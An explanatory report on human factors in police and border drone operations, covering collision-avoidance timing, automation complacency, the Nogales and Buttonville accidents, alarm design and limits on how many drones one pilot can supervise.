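Flying lower is the simplest remedy. A drone that is already 60 metres below the helicopter doesn't have to manoeuvre, which is part of the reasoning behind the approvals for flights up to 200 feet. This works less well at a police incident, where a police or medical helicopter may descend to the same height. Those crews can at least be reached by radio before they arrive. Flying lower also brings the drone closer to cranes.

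### Letting the drone move first

Monk concluded that pilots would probably need help from automation at detection ranges below 2.5 nautical miles. Small drones will often have detection ranges this short. An automatic descent would remove the pilot's 10 seconds and the wait for the command, so the drone would need only 16 of the 26.7 seconds available.

False manoeuvres are the main objection. The software might mistake a bird for an aircraft, or react to a helicopter that was about to turn away. The drone could then descend onto a roof, or lose sight of an armed suspect just as an officer rounds the corner. If one flight in 50 included a false descent, a programme like the one in Dallas, with 27 flights a day, would have one about every two days, and its pilots would soon want to turn the feature off.

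Software can also mishandle a real encounter. When Stroeve and colleagues simulated a pilot who followed the ACAS Xu guidance closely, the drone turned away from the other aircraft, then back towards its course, then away again. They cite earlier simulations in which aircraft with ACAS Xu lost separation in 25% of runs, while aircraft with an alternative system that used both aircraft's planned routes never did. Eight of the nine professional remote pilots who watched videos of the two systems preferred the alternative, and the ninth had no preference. But Stroeve's institute developed the alternative's software, and a police drone will rarely have access to a passing helicopter's planned route.

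Pilots make similar mistakes. Stroeve's team also describes tests of an early version of ACAS Xu in which human pilots lost separation because they returned to their route too soon, chose a poor manoeuvre or spent too long talking to air traffic control. Both automatic descent and a pilot's manoeuvre can therefore fail to avoid a helicopter, but automatic descent starts about 10 seconds earlier. An unnecessary descent usually loses a short stretch of video, whereas a collision could kill the people in the helicopter. These differences favour automatic descent wherever the drone has reliable information about what is underneath it.

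The timings can give the pilot a chance to act before the drone descends automatically. If detection takes 1 second and the descent takes 15, the drone can wait up to 10 seconds after the alert and still get down in time. During the wait, the pilot can choose a better escape or cancel a false alarm. If no command arrives, the drone descends. Rorie's pilots typically acted in 8.1 seconds with a combined display, so they would often have acted before the automatic descent began. Waiting the full 10 seconds leaves almost no margin for a slow descent or a faster helicopter, so 5 might be wiser. The drone must also be able to descend without a message from the control room, in case the link is down.

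The drone has no time for such a wait as it approaches the crane. If it flies at 10 metres a second and the crane becomes recognisable on the video at 50 metres, the pilot has 5 seconds and could spend all of them noticing it. Obstacle avoidance therefore has to brake without waiting for the pilot's approval. When it is off, as Skydio advises in rain, the pilot needs to fly slowly enough to have time to notice the crane and react. At 3 metres a second, the pilot would have almost 17 seconds.

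### A wrong target gives more time but no alert

The same calculation applies to a surveillance error, although the officers now make the manoeuvre. Suppose they are three minutes away when the drone starts to follow the second person in a red jacket. If the pilot needs 10 seconds to decide that the identification is doubtful, and 20 to tell the officers and hear them acknowledge it, the pilot has 150 seconds to notice the error, many times as long as in the helicopter example.

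But NASA measured all of its response times from an alert. A coloured symbol appears on the map, and for an urgent conflict a voice also tells the pilot to manoeuvre immediately. The pilot gets no such alert when the tracker changes targets under the bridge, so no measured response time applies there. The extra two and a half minutes will help only if something prompts the pilot to check the person's shoes.

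## Find out whether the pilot notices and understands a failure

A pilot who glances at the tracked person's shoes is checking the tracker without a prompt. Few people keep checking when the tracker is usually right, so an assessor should ask what would make this pilot look. The assessor should also ask what would make the pilot notice a flight error. Some errors set off an alarm, which doesn't help if the pilot mistakes it for something else, and others appear only as a number that has stopped changing.

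### Why watching is harder than it looks

Attention declines when little happens. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites an experiment in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% within the first 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, cites a similar decline among people watching for threat warnings in a 32.4-minute simulated drone mission. Many small-drone flights are shorter than that, and a busy Dallas pilot is more likely to be distracted than bored, so this is mainly a problem for border crews whose aircraft stay up all night.

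*Automation complacency*, which means checking an automated system less because it usually works, can affect both whether a pilot notices a failure and whether they understand it. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people who work with extremely reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of an error. If obstacle avoidance has worked on 500 flights, a pilot who has to describe a suspect has good reason to watch the suspect instead of checking it on the next flight.

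Remote pilots also miss cues that a pilot on board would sense directly. In Marchbank's *The unseen hand*, the human factors researcher Alan Hobbs points out that they may not know the aircraft is in turbulence or hail, and can't smell smoke. A crew on board hears and feels an engine stop, but a remote pilot needs a signal that someone has designed.

Then the pilot has to make sense of the signal. A pilot who has been flying by hand already knows roughly how high and fast the aircraft is going and what it was doing a moment ago, but one who has been watching the camera picture may have to work this out first, along with which automatic mode is on. Hobbs adds that people who go suddenly from a dull shift to an emergency may be startled.

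### What people miss in experiments

In the best-known experiment on complacency, published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had people operate a simple flight simulator in half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the software missed, which were about one in eight for some participants and nearly half for others. When the software's reliability stayed constant, participants missed about two-thirds of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes, they missed only about a fifth. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges did far better.

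Other researchers have replicated the basic effect. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency among both experienced operators and novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it. It occurred mostly when people had several things to do at once, as pilots do on most police flights.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment on whether people notice when automation gets slightly worse without warning. Sixty people used an aid that was initially either 75% or 90% reliable. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. People were more likely to report a problem when the drop was larger and when they had watched the aid for longer, up to 100 trials. They reported small drops less often if the aid had started at 90%. A police pilot could have the same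 trouble with an obstacle detector that gets slightly worse after a software update, although the experiment used a laboratory task, not a flight.

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds didn't wander more when they supervised more reliable automation. The study had 16 participants, all volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, which is too few to rule out a modest effect. Still, a dull task might be enough to make a pilot's mind wander, even when the pilot doesn't trust the software.

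In *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that the effects on drone operators depended on how often and how badly the automation failed. They suggest that designers could raise operators' trust through training and better systems. That might reduce the workload after a failure, but operators who trust the automation more may also check it less. It seems safer to aim for trust that matches how reliable the system has been.

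All these experiments, like NASA's tests of traffic alerts, fit many failures into a short time, so their figures probably understate how easily pilots miss a real failure. A police department can't use these figures as its own miss rate.

### An engine stops near Nogales

On 24 April 2006, a CBP Predator B (also called the MQ-9) took off from Sierra Vista, Arizona, nearly two hours late. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot's console had failed to connect to the aircraft. A technician swapped its main processor card with the one in the console beside it, after which both worked. A log in the ground station listed 16 occasions since December when a console's screens had frozen. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, criticises staff for accepting these freezes as routine and restarting the equipment without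 finding the cause.

The two consoles were nearly identical. The pilot flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Both had a lever whose function depended on what the console controlled. On the flying console, the forward position kept fuel flowing and the middle position shut the engine down. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris, and people normally left it in the middle.

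The pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3 a.m. Soon afterwards his lower screen went blank, then came back with frozen data. He decided to fly from the camera console instead, and the agent got up and left. The checklist called for a pilot in each seat and for matching the levers before the switch. CBP's procedure allowed the technician to take the second seat. The pilot, who later said he was in a hurry, did not use the checklist or match the levers.

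At 3:32:57, control passed to the camera console, where the lever was in the middle position, which cut off the fuel. Four seconds later, an engine-out warning appeared on the console's lower screen. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. An alarm also sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and the technician who heard it thought the aircraft had lost its satellite connection.

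The screen layout made the mistake harder to spot. On the flying console, engine readings on the upper screen turned red when they fell too low. The camera console didn't normally show them there, because a camera operator doesn't need them. Its lower screen highlighted several warnings at once without ranking them. The pilot thought the camera console had frozen too, but the recorded data later showed that it hadn't.

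The crew then responded to the wrong problem by shutting down the ground transmitter to start the aircraft's lost-link procedure. The aircraft was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a stored route until somebody restored contact, but without engine power it could only glide. The last data arrived at 3:35:03, just over two minutes after the engine-out warning. The pilot had phoned his instructor, who was in a building across the ramp. The instructor came in, looked at the levers and said they were in the wrong position.

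By then it was too late to move the lever, because the aircraft was descending out of radio range. To save its battery, it had switched off its satellite link, which the automatic restart needed, and its transponder, which identified it to air traffic control. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency. At about 3:50 the aircraft hit rising ground within 100 yards of a house, but no one was hurt.

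The pilot had enough time and the right control in front of him. The Board concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. Two years earlier, a US Coast Guard crew had shut down the engine of a very similar drone in the same way, then restarted it.

The Board named two probable causes: the pilot did not use the checklist, and no instructor was in the ground station. CBP had approved him to fly only with an instructor there. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B, and his training records listed no specific practice in switching consoles. The Board also blamed the unresolved lockups, poor maintenance by the manufacturer and CBP's weak supervision of the programme. Although the Board named the pilot's error first, most of its 17 recommendations to CBP concerned equipment, maintenance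 and organisation. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists five more for the FAA, including one to apply the established emergency procedures for piloted aircraft to drones.

Marchbank describes a US Air Force pilot whose workstation froze near Grand Forks, North Dakota, in August 2021, 14 hours into the flight of a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. The aircraft would have made a normal approach by itself if the pilot had cut the link. He left it connected, so the aircraft arrived too high, missed the runway and crashed. At Nogales, by contrast, the crew needed to keep the link and move a lever. A pilot who has learned only one response to a frozen screen may therefore make things worse.

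### Two people watching the same picture at Buttonville

Four days after the Grand Forks crash, a York Regional Police pilot was helping officers look for a possibly armed person near Toronto/Buttonville Municipal Airport. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A21O0069* shows where everyone was looking.

The police unit asked its drone pilots to operate the aircraft and camera at the same time. Since this kept their eyes on a screen, a *visual observer* was supposed to watch the drone. Canadian rules define the observer as a trained crew member, but the force's directive required only that the observer belong to a police service. Shortly after take-off, the pilot asked a group of nearby officers for someone to watch the drone. One agreed, but the pilot didn't tell him what to do, and the officer didn't know that he had to keep the drone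 in sight.

On the second flight, the pilot left the drone hovering at 400 feet beneath the approach to Runway 15. He flew using the camera view on his controller. He was also listening to the police radio and a separate aviation radio, and answering questions from officers watching the video. The force's guidance also required him to stay in touch with the observer. The observer spent much of the flight looking at a television on the police vehicle, which showed the camera picture but not the drone's height or any traffic warnings.

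Meanwhile, a student and an instructor were bringing a Cessna 172 in to land. At about 12:57 they announced on the airport's frequency that they were joining the circuit. The drone pilot had a radio tuned to that frequency but didn't remember hearing any call, and he didn't hear the engine either. At 13:01 the Cessna hit the drone, which had been hovering for more than two minutes. The Cessna's crew felt a bump, suspected a bird and landed safely with a damaged engine cowling.

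The drone had an ADS-B receiver, but the Cessna had no ADS-B transmitter, so the pilot got no traffic warning. DJI's software normally makes pilots confirm that they have permission before flying near an airport, but DJI had unlocked the police force's drones at its request, so the prompt didn't appear. The pilot knew he needed permission but didn't ask for it because the operation was urgent, he had seen no aircraft while setting up, and the aviation radio had been quiet. When investigators later applied to fly at the same place and height, air traffic control refused and told them to reapply for 100 feet.

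The investigators concluded that the drone pilot was probably *task saturated*, meaning that he had more to do than he could do properly. The Cessna's crew were looking out for traffic, but a small black drone against a city would have been very hard to see. An untrained observer who had looked up might have missed the Cessna too, because an aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the observer's view. But the Cessna's crew made a radio call about four minutes before the collision, which left plenty of time for the drone to descend.

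### No signal, a missed signal or the wrong meaning

In both accidents, people failed to get information in three different ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What went wrong | Nogales | Buttonville | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | The console gave no message that it had frozen; the second console's upper screen showed no engine data | No traffic alert, because the Cessna lacked ADS-B; no prompt to confirm permission | Alarm design |
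| Signal missed | Engine-out warning among several others on the lower screen | The Cessna's radio call and engine noise | Crew roles |
| Signal misunderstood | The technician took the fault tone for a lost satellite link; the pilot took the console for frozen | The pilot took a quiet radio as a sign that there was little traffic | Training |

A distinct engine alarm would have helped the Nogales technician as much as training would. If a department responds to every incident with more training, its pilots may still have equipment that can't alert them to a failure.

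### Alarm design and the cost of false alarms

The NTSB asked CBP to have the manufacturer give serious faults distinct visual and audible warnings, ranked by urgency. A spoken "engine out" warning would have been hard to mistake for a satellite problem. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes a similar change. Operators had been comparing the drone's readings with a manufacturer's checklist by hand, so researchers tested a display with orange and red fault indicators.

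Sometimes a designer can remove the need for the pilot to notice a failure. A proposal made after the Nogales crash would have blocked switching control between consoles while their levers were in different positions. This would have prevented the shutdown without adding another alarm, although the Board had not received enough detail to judge whether the change worked.

An alarm can also use a sense that isn't already busy. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vest that vibrated to show a hazard's direction. Eighteen postgraduates and research staff monitored a simulated car or drone as other vehicles approached, in sessions of up to two hours. With screens alone, participants rated their awareness at about 16 for the drone and 21 for the car (higher is better). With the vest added,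 the drone score rose to 21.5, and reported workload did not increase significantly.

This is encouraging, but participants rated their own awareness, and the reported results don't include the share of hazards they missed. A beep also announced the start of every hazard, so nobody had to notice one unprompted. The vest is worth testing with police pilots before anyone buys it in bulk.

An alarm that catches more failures usually also gives more false alarms, which can slow later responses, as with traffic alerts. When an alarm misses failures, people learn to keep checking the equipment while the alarm is silent, which takes attention from other work. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, recorded where people looked while an imperfect monitor tracked a simulated drone's systems. Chancey and Yamani (2026),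 in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, gave 68 people a drone collision aid that tended either to miss hazards or to raise false alarms. They wanted to know whether the two kinds of error affect people differently because of trust in the aid or because of how noticeable each kind is.

When real failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. DroneLife puts equipment failures, GPS malfunctions and lost links among commercial US operators at roughly one per 1,000 flight hours, though this trade-press figure is only a rough guide. At that rate, a police programme that flew 27 missions a day, each lasting 20 minutes, would fly 9 hours a day and have one such failure about every 111 days. If its alarm sounded falsely on one flight in 50, it would produce about 60 false alarms in the same period. A pilot who assumed that every alarm was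 false would be right about 98% of the time.

Ranking alarms by urgency helps. A department can reserve the loudest alarm for faults that need action within seconds and show the rest as quieter notices. It should also log every alarm and whether it was real, because pilots will form their own rough estimate of how often alarms are false.

The red jacket tracker needs its own alarm. It could prompt the pilot to confirm the person's identity after losing sight of them for more than a moment, or when someone in similar clothes is nearby. The prompt should come before the pilot radios another direction. Prompting after every brief loss would be less useful, because in a street full of trees and buses this might happen several times a minute, and the pilot would soon confirm without looking. A department can replay old footage to find out how many prompts each setting would produce.

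### Give somebody the job of watching

The 1993 experiments support a separate monitoring role, because people caught far more failures when they had no other task. The role only helps if the second person watches something the pilot isn't watching. At Buttonville, two people were watching the camera picture and nobody was watching the sky. At Nogales, the technician was nearby, but nobody made him act as co-pilot for the switch.

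Inspection pilots interviewed for *SafeSpect* (2025) described the same conflict. The law required them to keep the drone in sight, but they needed the camera view to navigate and find defects. A trained observer can take over one of these jobs. York police now require an observer on every operational flight and have written a card that explains the role. The investigation report gives no figures on whether this has reduced near misses.

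For border flights, the NTSB recommended that a backup pilot, or someone who could provide the same level of safety, be readily available. Many smaller operators don't have one. Ley and Carnaroli (2026), in *How the World Is Addressing Human Factors in Drone Operations*, report that 58% of the drone operators who submit reports to NASA's aviation safety system work alone. They recommend using a checklist rigorously to replace some of the checks a colleague would make. That's good advice for an ordinary flight, but the Nogales pilot skipped his checklist and the York pilot relied on memory, both because they were in a hurry. A second person can at least remind a hurried pilot to use the checklist.

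Hobbs suggests borrowing the airlines' *sterile cockpit*, a rule against unnecessary conversation at critical times. In a crime centre, someone other than the pilot could answer questions about the video. The observer also needs to know when to interrupt the pilot. An observer who calls out every distant aeroplane becomes another source of false alarms for the pilot to ignore.

### Let pilots meet failures in training

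In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures makes people less complacent. They had 24 people operate a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the software fail during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, though still not completely. The experiment was small and didn't involve aircraft, but it supports practising failures more than just telling pilots to stay alert.

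Training also has to cover what signals mean and which ones can be absent. The York pilot needed to know that silence on the radio doesn't prove that the sky is empty. A Nogales-style exercise could freeze one console, play a familiar tone for an unfamiliar fault, and make the pilot find out what still works before choosing a response. This may lead to some unnecessary interventions, because a pilot who has just met six failures in an afternoon may distrust a working system the next morning. Exercises should therefore include normal flights and false alarms, and pilots should get credit for leaving a working system alone.

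### The case for more automation

Both accidents involved human errors that software could have prevented or corrected. A computer can easily detect a lever mismatch, and the NTSB asked for a way to restart the engine during a lost link, such as an automatic restart. Marchbank quotes Cameron Devries, a manager at the drone maker Textron Systems, who favours software that automatically starts the emergency procedure after an engine failure, which gives the operator more time to think. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites evidence that automation may be better at handling failures when time is very short, while people should handle most other failures.

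The accident data don't show how much this would help. DroneLife reports that human factors contributed to 60.2% of 221 early military drone accidents. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but "human factors" can include a confusing console as well as poor flying. The figure also doesn't compare automated with manual flights, and nobody appears to have published accident rates that do so for similar police or border missions.

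*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* also describes a trade-off in which more automation improves performance on routine work but makes people worse at noticing and handling its failures. This is a good reason to automate responses that engineers can specify and test in advance, such as refusing an unsafe console switch, but it gives less reason to trust a pilot to rescue the mission when the software encounters a situation nobody planned for.

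At Buttonville, automation was already holding the drone in position, so the pilot could attend to the camera, the radios and his colleagues' questions. He used none of the freed attention to look for the Cessna.

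## Decide how many drones one pilot may supervise

The York pilot at Buttonville had only one drone, which was hovering. Some American police pilots may now fly four at once. Each extra drone adds work and may have to wait while the pilot deals with another, so an assessor has to ask the earlier questions about time and attention again.

### Why departments want more drones per pilot

Player and Stoltz call staffing the biggest hurdle for a growing drone programme. Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026) reports that their chief executive at Skydio, Adam Bry, made the same case to a conference of crime centre staff. He said a city with 15 docks might find 15 operators, but 44 would be much harder, and 168 would mean "a gymnasium full of people flying drones". Skydio sells the software that lets one pilot fly several drones, so it gains if departments accept this argument. Even so, staffing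 a single pilot's seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time officers before allowing for leave.

But Bry's comparison counts docks, and a drone in its dock doesn't need a pilot. Dallas has eight docks and flies about 27 missions in a ten-hour day. If each mission lasts 20 minutes, fewer than one drone is in the air on average. If calls also arrive at random, three or more drones would be in the air only about 6% of the time, so two pilots with one drone each could cover most of the day. According to DroneXL (2026), Las Vegas police made over 10,000 flights in 2025, also about 27 a day.

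These averages understate how many pilots a department needs, because calls cluster at times like Saturday night and a larger network leads to more flights. The department should still count how many drones it has in the air during its busiest hours before deciding that each pilot must supervise four.

Two of the police uses that Skydio describes need only two drones. In one, a fresh drone relieves another whose battery is low. In the other, a new call comes in as the first drone is finishing, and the pilot launches a second while the first flies itself home. Four drones at once make more sense for preplanned patrols and inspections.

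### The police approvals and the FAA's reasons

Las Vegas police and Skydio announced the first of these approvals in September 2025. It lets one pilot fly up to four X10s at once instead of the usual one. According to Skydio's *Part 107 Certificate of Waiver*, a summary on the company's website, the drones may fly no farther than three miles and no higher than 200 feet, except within 50 feet of a structure. They may fly over people only with a parachute. The height limit reduces both the risk and the pilot's workload, because a drone at 200 feet rarely meets a helicopter.

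The New York Power Authority, an electricity utility, received a similar approval in January 2026. On 26 March, Skydio announced 12 more for public safety agencies, including the police in New York, San Francisco, Oklahoma City and Omaha. DroneXL says these approvals came through the Part 91 route for public agencies, whereas Skydio's summary lists Las Vegas under Part 107. An assessor should therefore get the certificate itself.

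FAA officials at a public-safety drone conference said the agency typically limits one pilot to about four drones (Zoldi, *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*). The limit depends on the automation, human factors and the complexity of the mission. John Meehan of the FAA said there would be no standard template because vendors' software and controls differ so much. An applicant must show that going from one drone to three doesn't make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely, and that the pilot's awareness and the crew's coordination hold up as the workload rises.

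These are good reasons to have a limit, but they don't explain why it should be four rather than two or six. The FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Safety Explanation Guidelines and Guiding Questions* (2023) asks applicants how the pilot will know that one drone has failed, respond if several fail together, and stop all the drones. It doesn't ask anyone to time a pilot doing these things, and its questions about multiple drones don't cover whether the pilot can keep track of the people the drones are watching.

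The number of approvals has probably grown since March. Bry said that more than 100 agencies were "enabled" for multi-drone operations with FAA permission. This is a vendor's count and may include departments that have never flown two drones together. DroneXL (2026) reported in August that the expedited waiver held by more than 1,000 agencies still assumes one pilot per drone, and that the FAA reviews anything beyond that case by case. Skydio calls the multi-drone waiver process "streamlined", which could also be true if the form is standard but each review is individual.

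DRONERESPONDERS (2026), a non-profit programme that promotes public-safety drones, wants one national waiver with standing authority for multi-drone missions. This would save small departments paperwork, but they would lose the only occasion when an outsider asks about their pilots' workload, unless the national waiver included its own test.

### A waiver for 20 drones, but not for police work

Private operators have permission for higher ratios. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, says one of its pilots may fly six at once, according to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. In July 2026, the FAA issued waiver 107W-2026-00207, which allows one pilot to fly up to 20.

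The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) was issued to Skydio, and its conditions suit inspection and site security. Routes must be planned in advance and stay within a property, a controlled area or a right of way, such as the land along a power line. The drones follow these routes automatically, but the pilot may fly by hand when necessary. A police department can't fly under Skydio's certificate because it is not transferable.

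The waiver also effectively rules out following a suspect. The drones may briefly cross over bystanders but may not hover, loiter or fly continuously above them. The red jacket mission would almost certainly break this condition, and nobody could have planned its route.

| What the waiver requires | How it helps a pilot with 20 drones |
|---|---|
| Software that monitors the health and position of every drone | The pilot doesn't have to check 20 sets of readings |
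| Alerts for degraded performance, a lost link, an intrusion or a drone leaving its area | The pilot has a prompt to look at the right drone |
| Preset emergency actions, such as returning, descending or holding position | A drone can respond while the pilot is busy |
| Independent flight termination on each drone, checked before every flight | A drone can recover safely if command and control fails |

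In this waiver, flight termination means a safe manoeuvre that keeps the drone inside its approved area, but on the X10's hand controller it means stopping the motors. The waiver also accepts an alert that is audible, visible or both, so a silent symbol on a screen showing 20 drones would comply. The Dorset pilot, who was flying only one drone, didn't remember seeing its silent battery message.

The pilot must also "ensure" that a failure of one drone doesn't interfere with any other. Pilots can't ensure this by watching, because it depends on how engineers designed the software. The pilot's position is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, although the certificate also makes a named person at Skydio responsible for the safety of the whole operation.

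Pilots need training in abnormal procedures and avoiding other aircraft, among other subjects, and must demonstrate their skills on the ground and in flight. Experienced pilots may do the waiver training in a simulator. The training has to match how Skydio will operate the drones, which presumably means practising with several. But the certificate doesn't require a measured test of the pilot's performance. It sets no response time, no share of alerts the pilot must catch and no number of drones for the demonstration. The application may contain more detail, since the certificate refers to it for the monitoring, alerts and emergency actions.

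The FAA was much more cautious a year earlier. Its *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Skydio required daylight and enough visual observers to watch the sky for two miles around the drone. Flights had to stop if another aircraft entered the area or the GPS signal deteriorated. The waiver's heading mentions flying several drones, but its list of waived regulations doesn't include the one-drone rule. The 2026 waiver requires neither daylight nor an observer. It relies mainly on low altitude, alerts and the drones' automatic responses, which may be reasonable over a fenced substation.

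### Estimate the pilot's capacity

Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can control. Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood described how to measure it in *Fan-out: Measuring human control of multiple robots* (2004). In its common form, the estimate is:

*drones per pilot = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a drone can safely go without the pilot's attention, and interaction time is how long the pilot needs to attend to it. Suppose a patrol drone can safely fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. The formula gives 120 / 30 + 1, or five drones. The pilot spends 30 seconds on each of the other four, and by then the first one needs attention again.

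Five drones fill all of this pilot's time, so if one takes 40 seconds instead of 30, the next has to wait.

Mary Cummings and P. J. Mitchell added this waiting time to the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). A drone may wait because the pilot is busy with another one, hasn't noticed that it needs help, or has to work out what it was doing. If these delays add 30 seconds to the denominator, the example becomes 120 / 60 + 1, or three drones. In the paper's simulations, waiting reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation.

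In an earlier study, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. Performance fell significantly at 16. The researchers suggested that people perform markedly worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. Each patrol drone in the example takes up 30 of every 150 seconds, or 20% of the pilot's time, so a 70% limit also allows three drones.

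All of these results depend on the neglect time someone chooses. A vendor might measure how long the drone can fly without hitting anything. A police supervisor might measure how long it can follow a suspect before it could be following someone else, and get a much shorter time. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that fan-out varies so widely with the task and controls that no universal number is practical.

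### When two drones need the pilot at once

Fan-out is based on averages and assumes that drones need help one at a time. In practice, two drones may need help within the same few seconds, after five minutes in which the pilot had nothing to do. If each drone independently needs attention 10% of the time, the chance that two or more need it at once rises quickly with the number in the air.

| Drones in the air | Total demand on the pilot's time | Share of time when two or more need attention |
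|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 40% | 5% |
| 6 | 60% | 11% |
| 10 | 100% | 26% |
| 20 | 200% | 61% |

With four drones, the pilot appears to have plenty of spare time on average. But at least one drone would be waiting for attention 5% of the time, which is half an hour of a ten-hour shift if all four stay in the air throughout. With 20 drones, there is enough work for two pilots, so one pilot would fall steadily behind. To keep the total workload below 70% of one pilot's time, each drone would have to need attention no more than 3.5% of the time, or about two seconds a minute. That might be possible on a fixed route around a warehouse.

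A drone that has finished its patrol can safely hover for a while until the pilot is free, but other delays use up the time a pilot has to avoid a collision. In the earlier helicopter example, a pilot with traffic and controls on one display had 2.4 seconds to spare. If that pilot first had to finish a five-second task with another drone, the descent would start too late.

### One helicopter, four drones

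The table assumes that each drone's problems are independent of the others'. This may be roughly true of a weak battery or a tracking error, but drones in the same city share the weather, the mobile network, the control software and the airspace.

If each drone needs attention independently of the others, all four would need it together 0.01% of the time, or less than four seconds in ten hours. A single 30-second network failure would last about eight times as long. The calculation is therefore least reliable for the emergencies that matter most, and a department should list the events that could affect every drone at once instead of estimating their likelihood from separate failure rates.

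Skydio's fleet-wide commands help with some of these events. If a helicopter approaches, the pilot can start all four drones descending at once. If the pilot had to command them separately at four seconds each, the last would start 12 seconds after the first. This makes the case for four drones considerably stronger.

A single command to all the drones works only if the same response suits each one. A pilot who has one drone over an armed man and three on routine calls may hesitate to send them all down because of a helicopter that might turn away. The command would be easier to use if the pilot could send it only to the drones near the helicopter, so an assessor should find out whether the software allows this.

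After a fleet-wide pause, the pilot has four interrupted missions to sort out and must decide which drone to restart first. One drone may have been following a suspect, who kept walking during the pause. The command spares the pilot from dealing with the drones one at a time during the emergency, but the pilot still has to do so afterwards.

If the network fails, the command doesn't reach any of the drones. Each one follows its own lost-link procedure, and several may fly home at about the same time. The department should ask whether the drones can avoid each other without the network, and whether two might try to use the same emergency landing point. It should then test both in an empty area.

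### What happens in experiments

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) give the most useful recent figures. They asked six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed in Singapore, to supervise simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The pilots wore a headset that showed the buildings and drones as a three-dimensional model. In each seven-minute session, they launched drones, changed their routes and dealt with GPS failures and collision warnings. The researchers paused the simulation three times, each time hiding the display and asking the pilots what was happening.

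| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status and safety (1 is highest) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (1 is highest) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload on a 10-point scale | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Ten drones covered nearly twice as many points as five, and each worked almost as efficiently. But with ten drones, the pilots' knowledge of which ones were in trouble, and why, was about a quarter lower. A police department that judges its multi-drone programme only by calls answered could miss the same decline.

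The pilots planned routes and took manual control more often with five drones than with 15, when they mostly let the software run and reacted to alerts. One pilot repeatedly went through a mental checklist of positions, progress, warning sounds and batteries. Most of the professional pilots thought five drones was realistic outside a simulator, and one said he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

Xu and colleagues conclude that 5 to 10 drones is a practical range, and treat their fan-out estimate of 10.6 as an upper bound. The awareness scores suggest that the top of that range may be too high. Real video delays and bad weather would make the work harder, and the researchers didn't test the pursuit of a moving person. Only six pilots took part, so the exact scores could easily change in a larger study. The experiment also doesn't establish that four drones are safe, because it had no condition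 with fewer than five.

Its results also don't include how many alerts the pilots missed or how long they took to answer the rest. No published experiment appears to have measured either for police pilots with four docked drones. Until one does, a department has to collect its own figures.

Hunt and colleagues examined how changes in the number of drones affect workload and accuracy. In two online studies, 34 members of the public watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and had to report the colour of the one that disappeared. People generally rated their workload the same or higher when the previous clip had shown slightly more drones than when it had shown the same number. Their accuracy fell when the number jumped by eight or more.

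The participants weren't pilots and controlled nothing, so the results are only suggestive for police work. Still, the lingering workload may matter in a crime centre, where a pilot who has just gone from four drones to three may look available for the next call before feeling ready for it.

*Adaptive assistance* gives the operator more help when the work becomes too much. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested it on people supervising simulated air and ground vehicles. The software measured how accurately each person noticed changes on the display, and switched on automatic target recognition only when that accuracy fell too low. People noticed more changes and reported less workload than with no automation, and the benefits were greater than when the automation was always on.

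Newer work has added more capable AI but hasn't settled how many drones one pilot can supervise with it. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) found that people in a simulated drone triage task rated their workload lower with AI assistance and reported high trust in it. These ratings don't show whether they caught the AI's mistakes, and someone who stops checking the software will also find the work easier.

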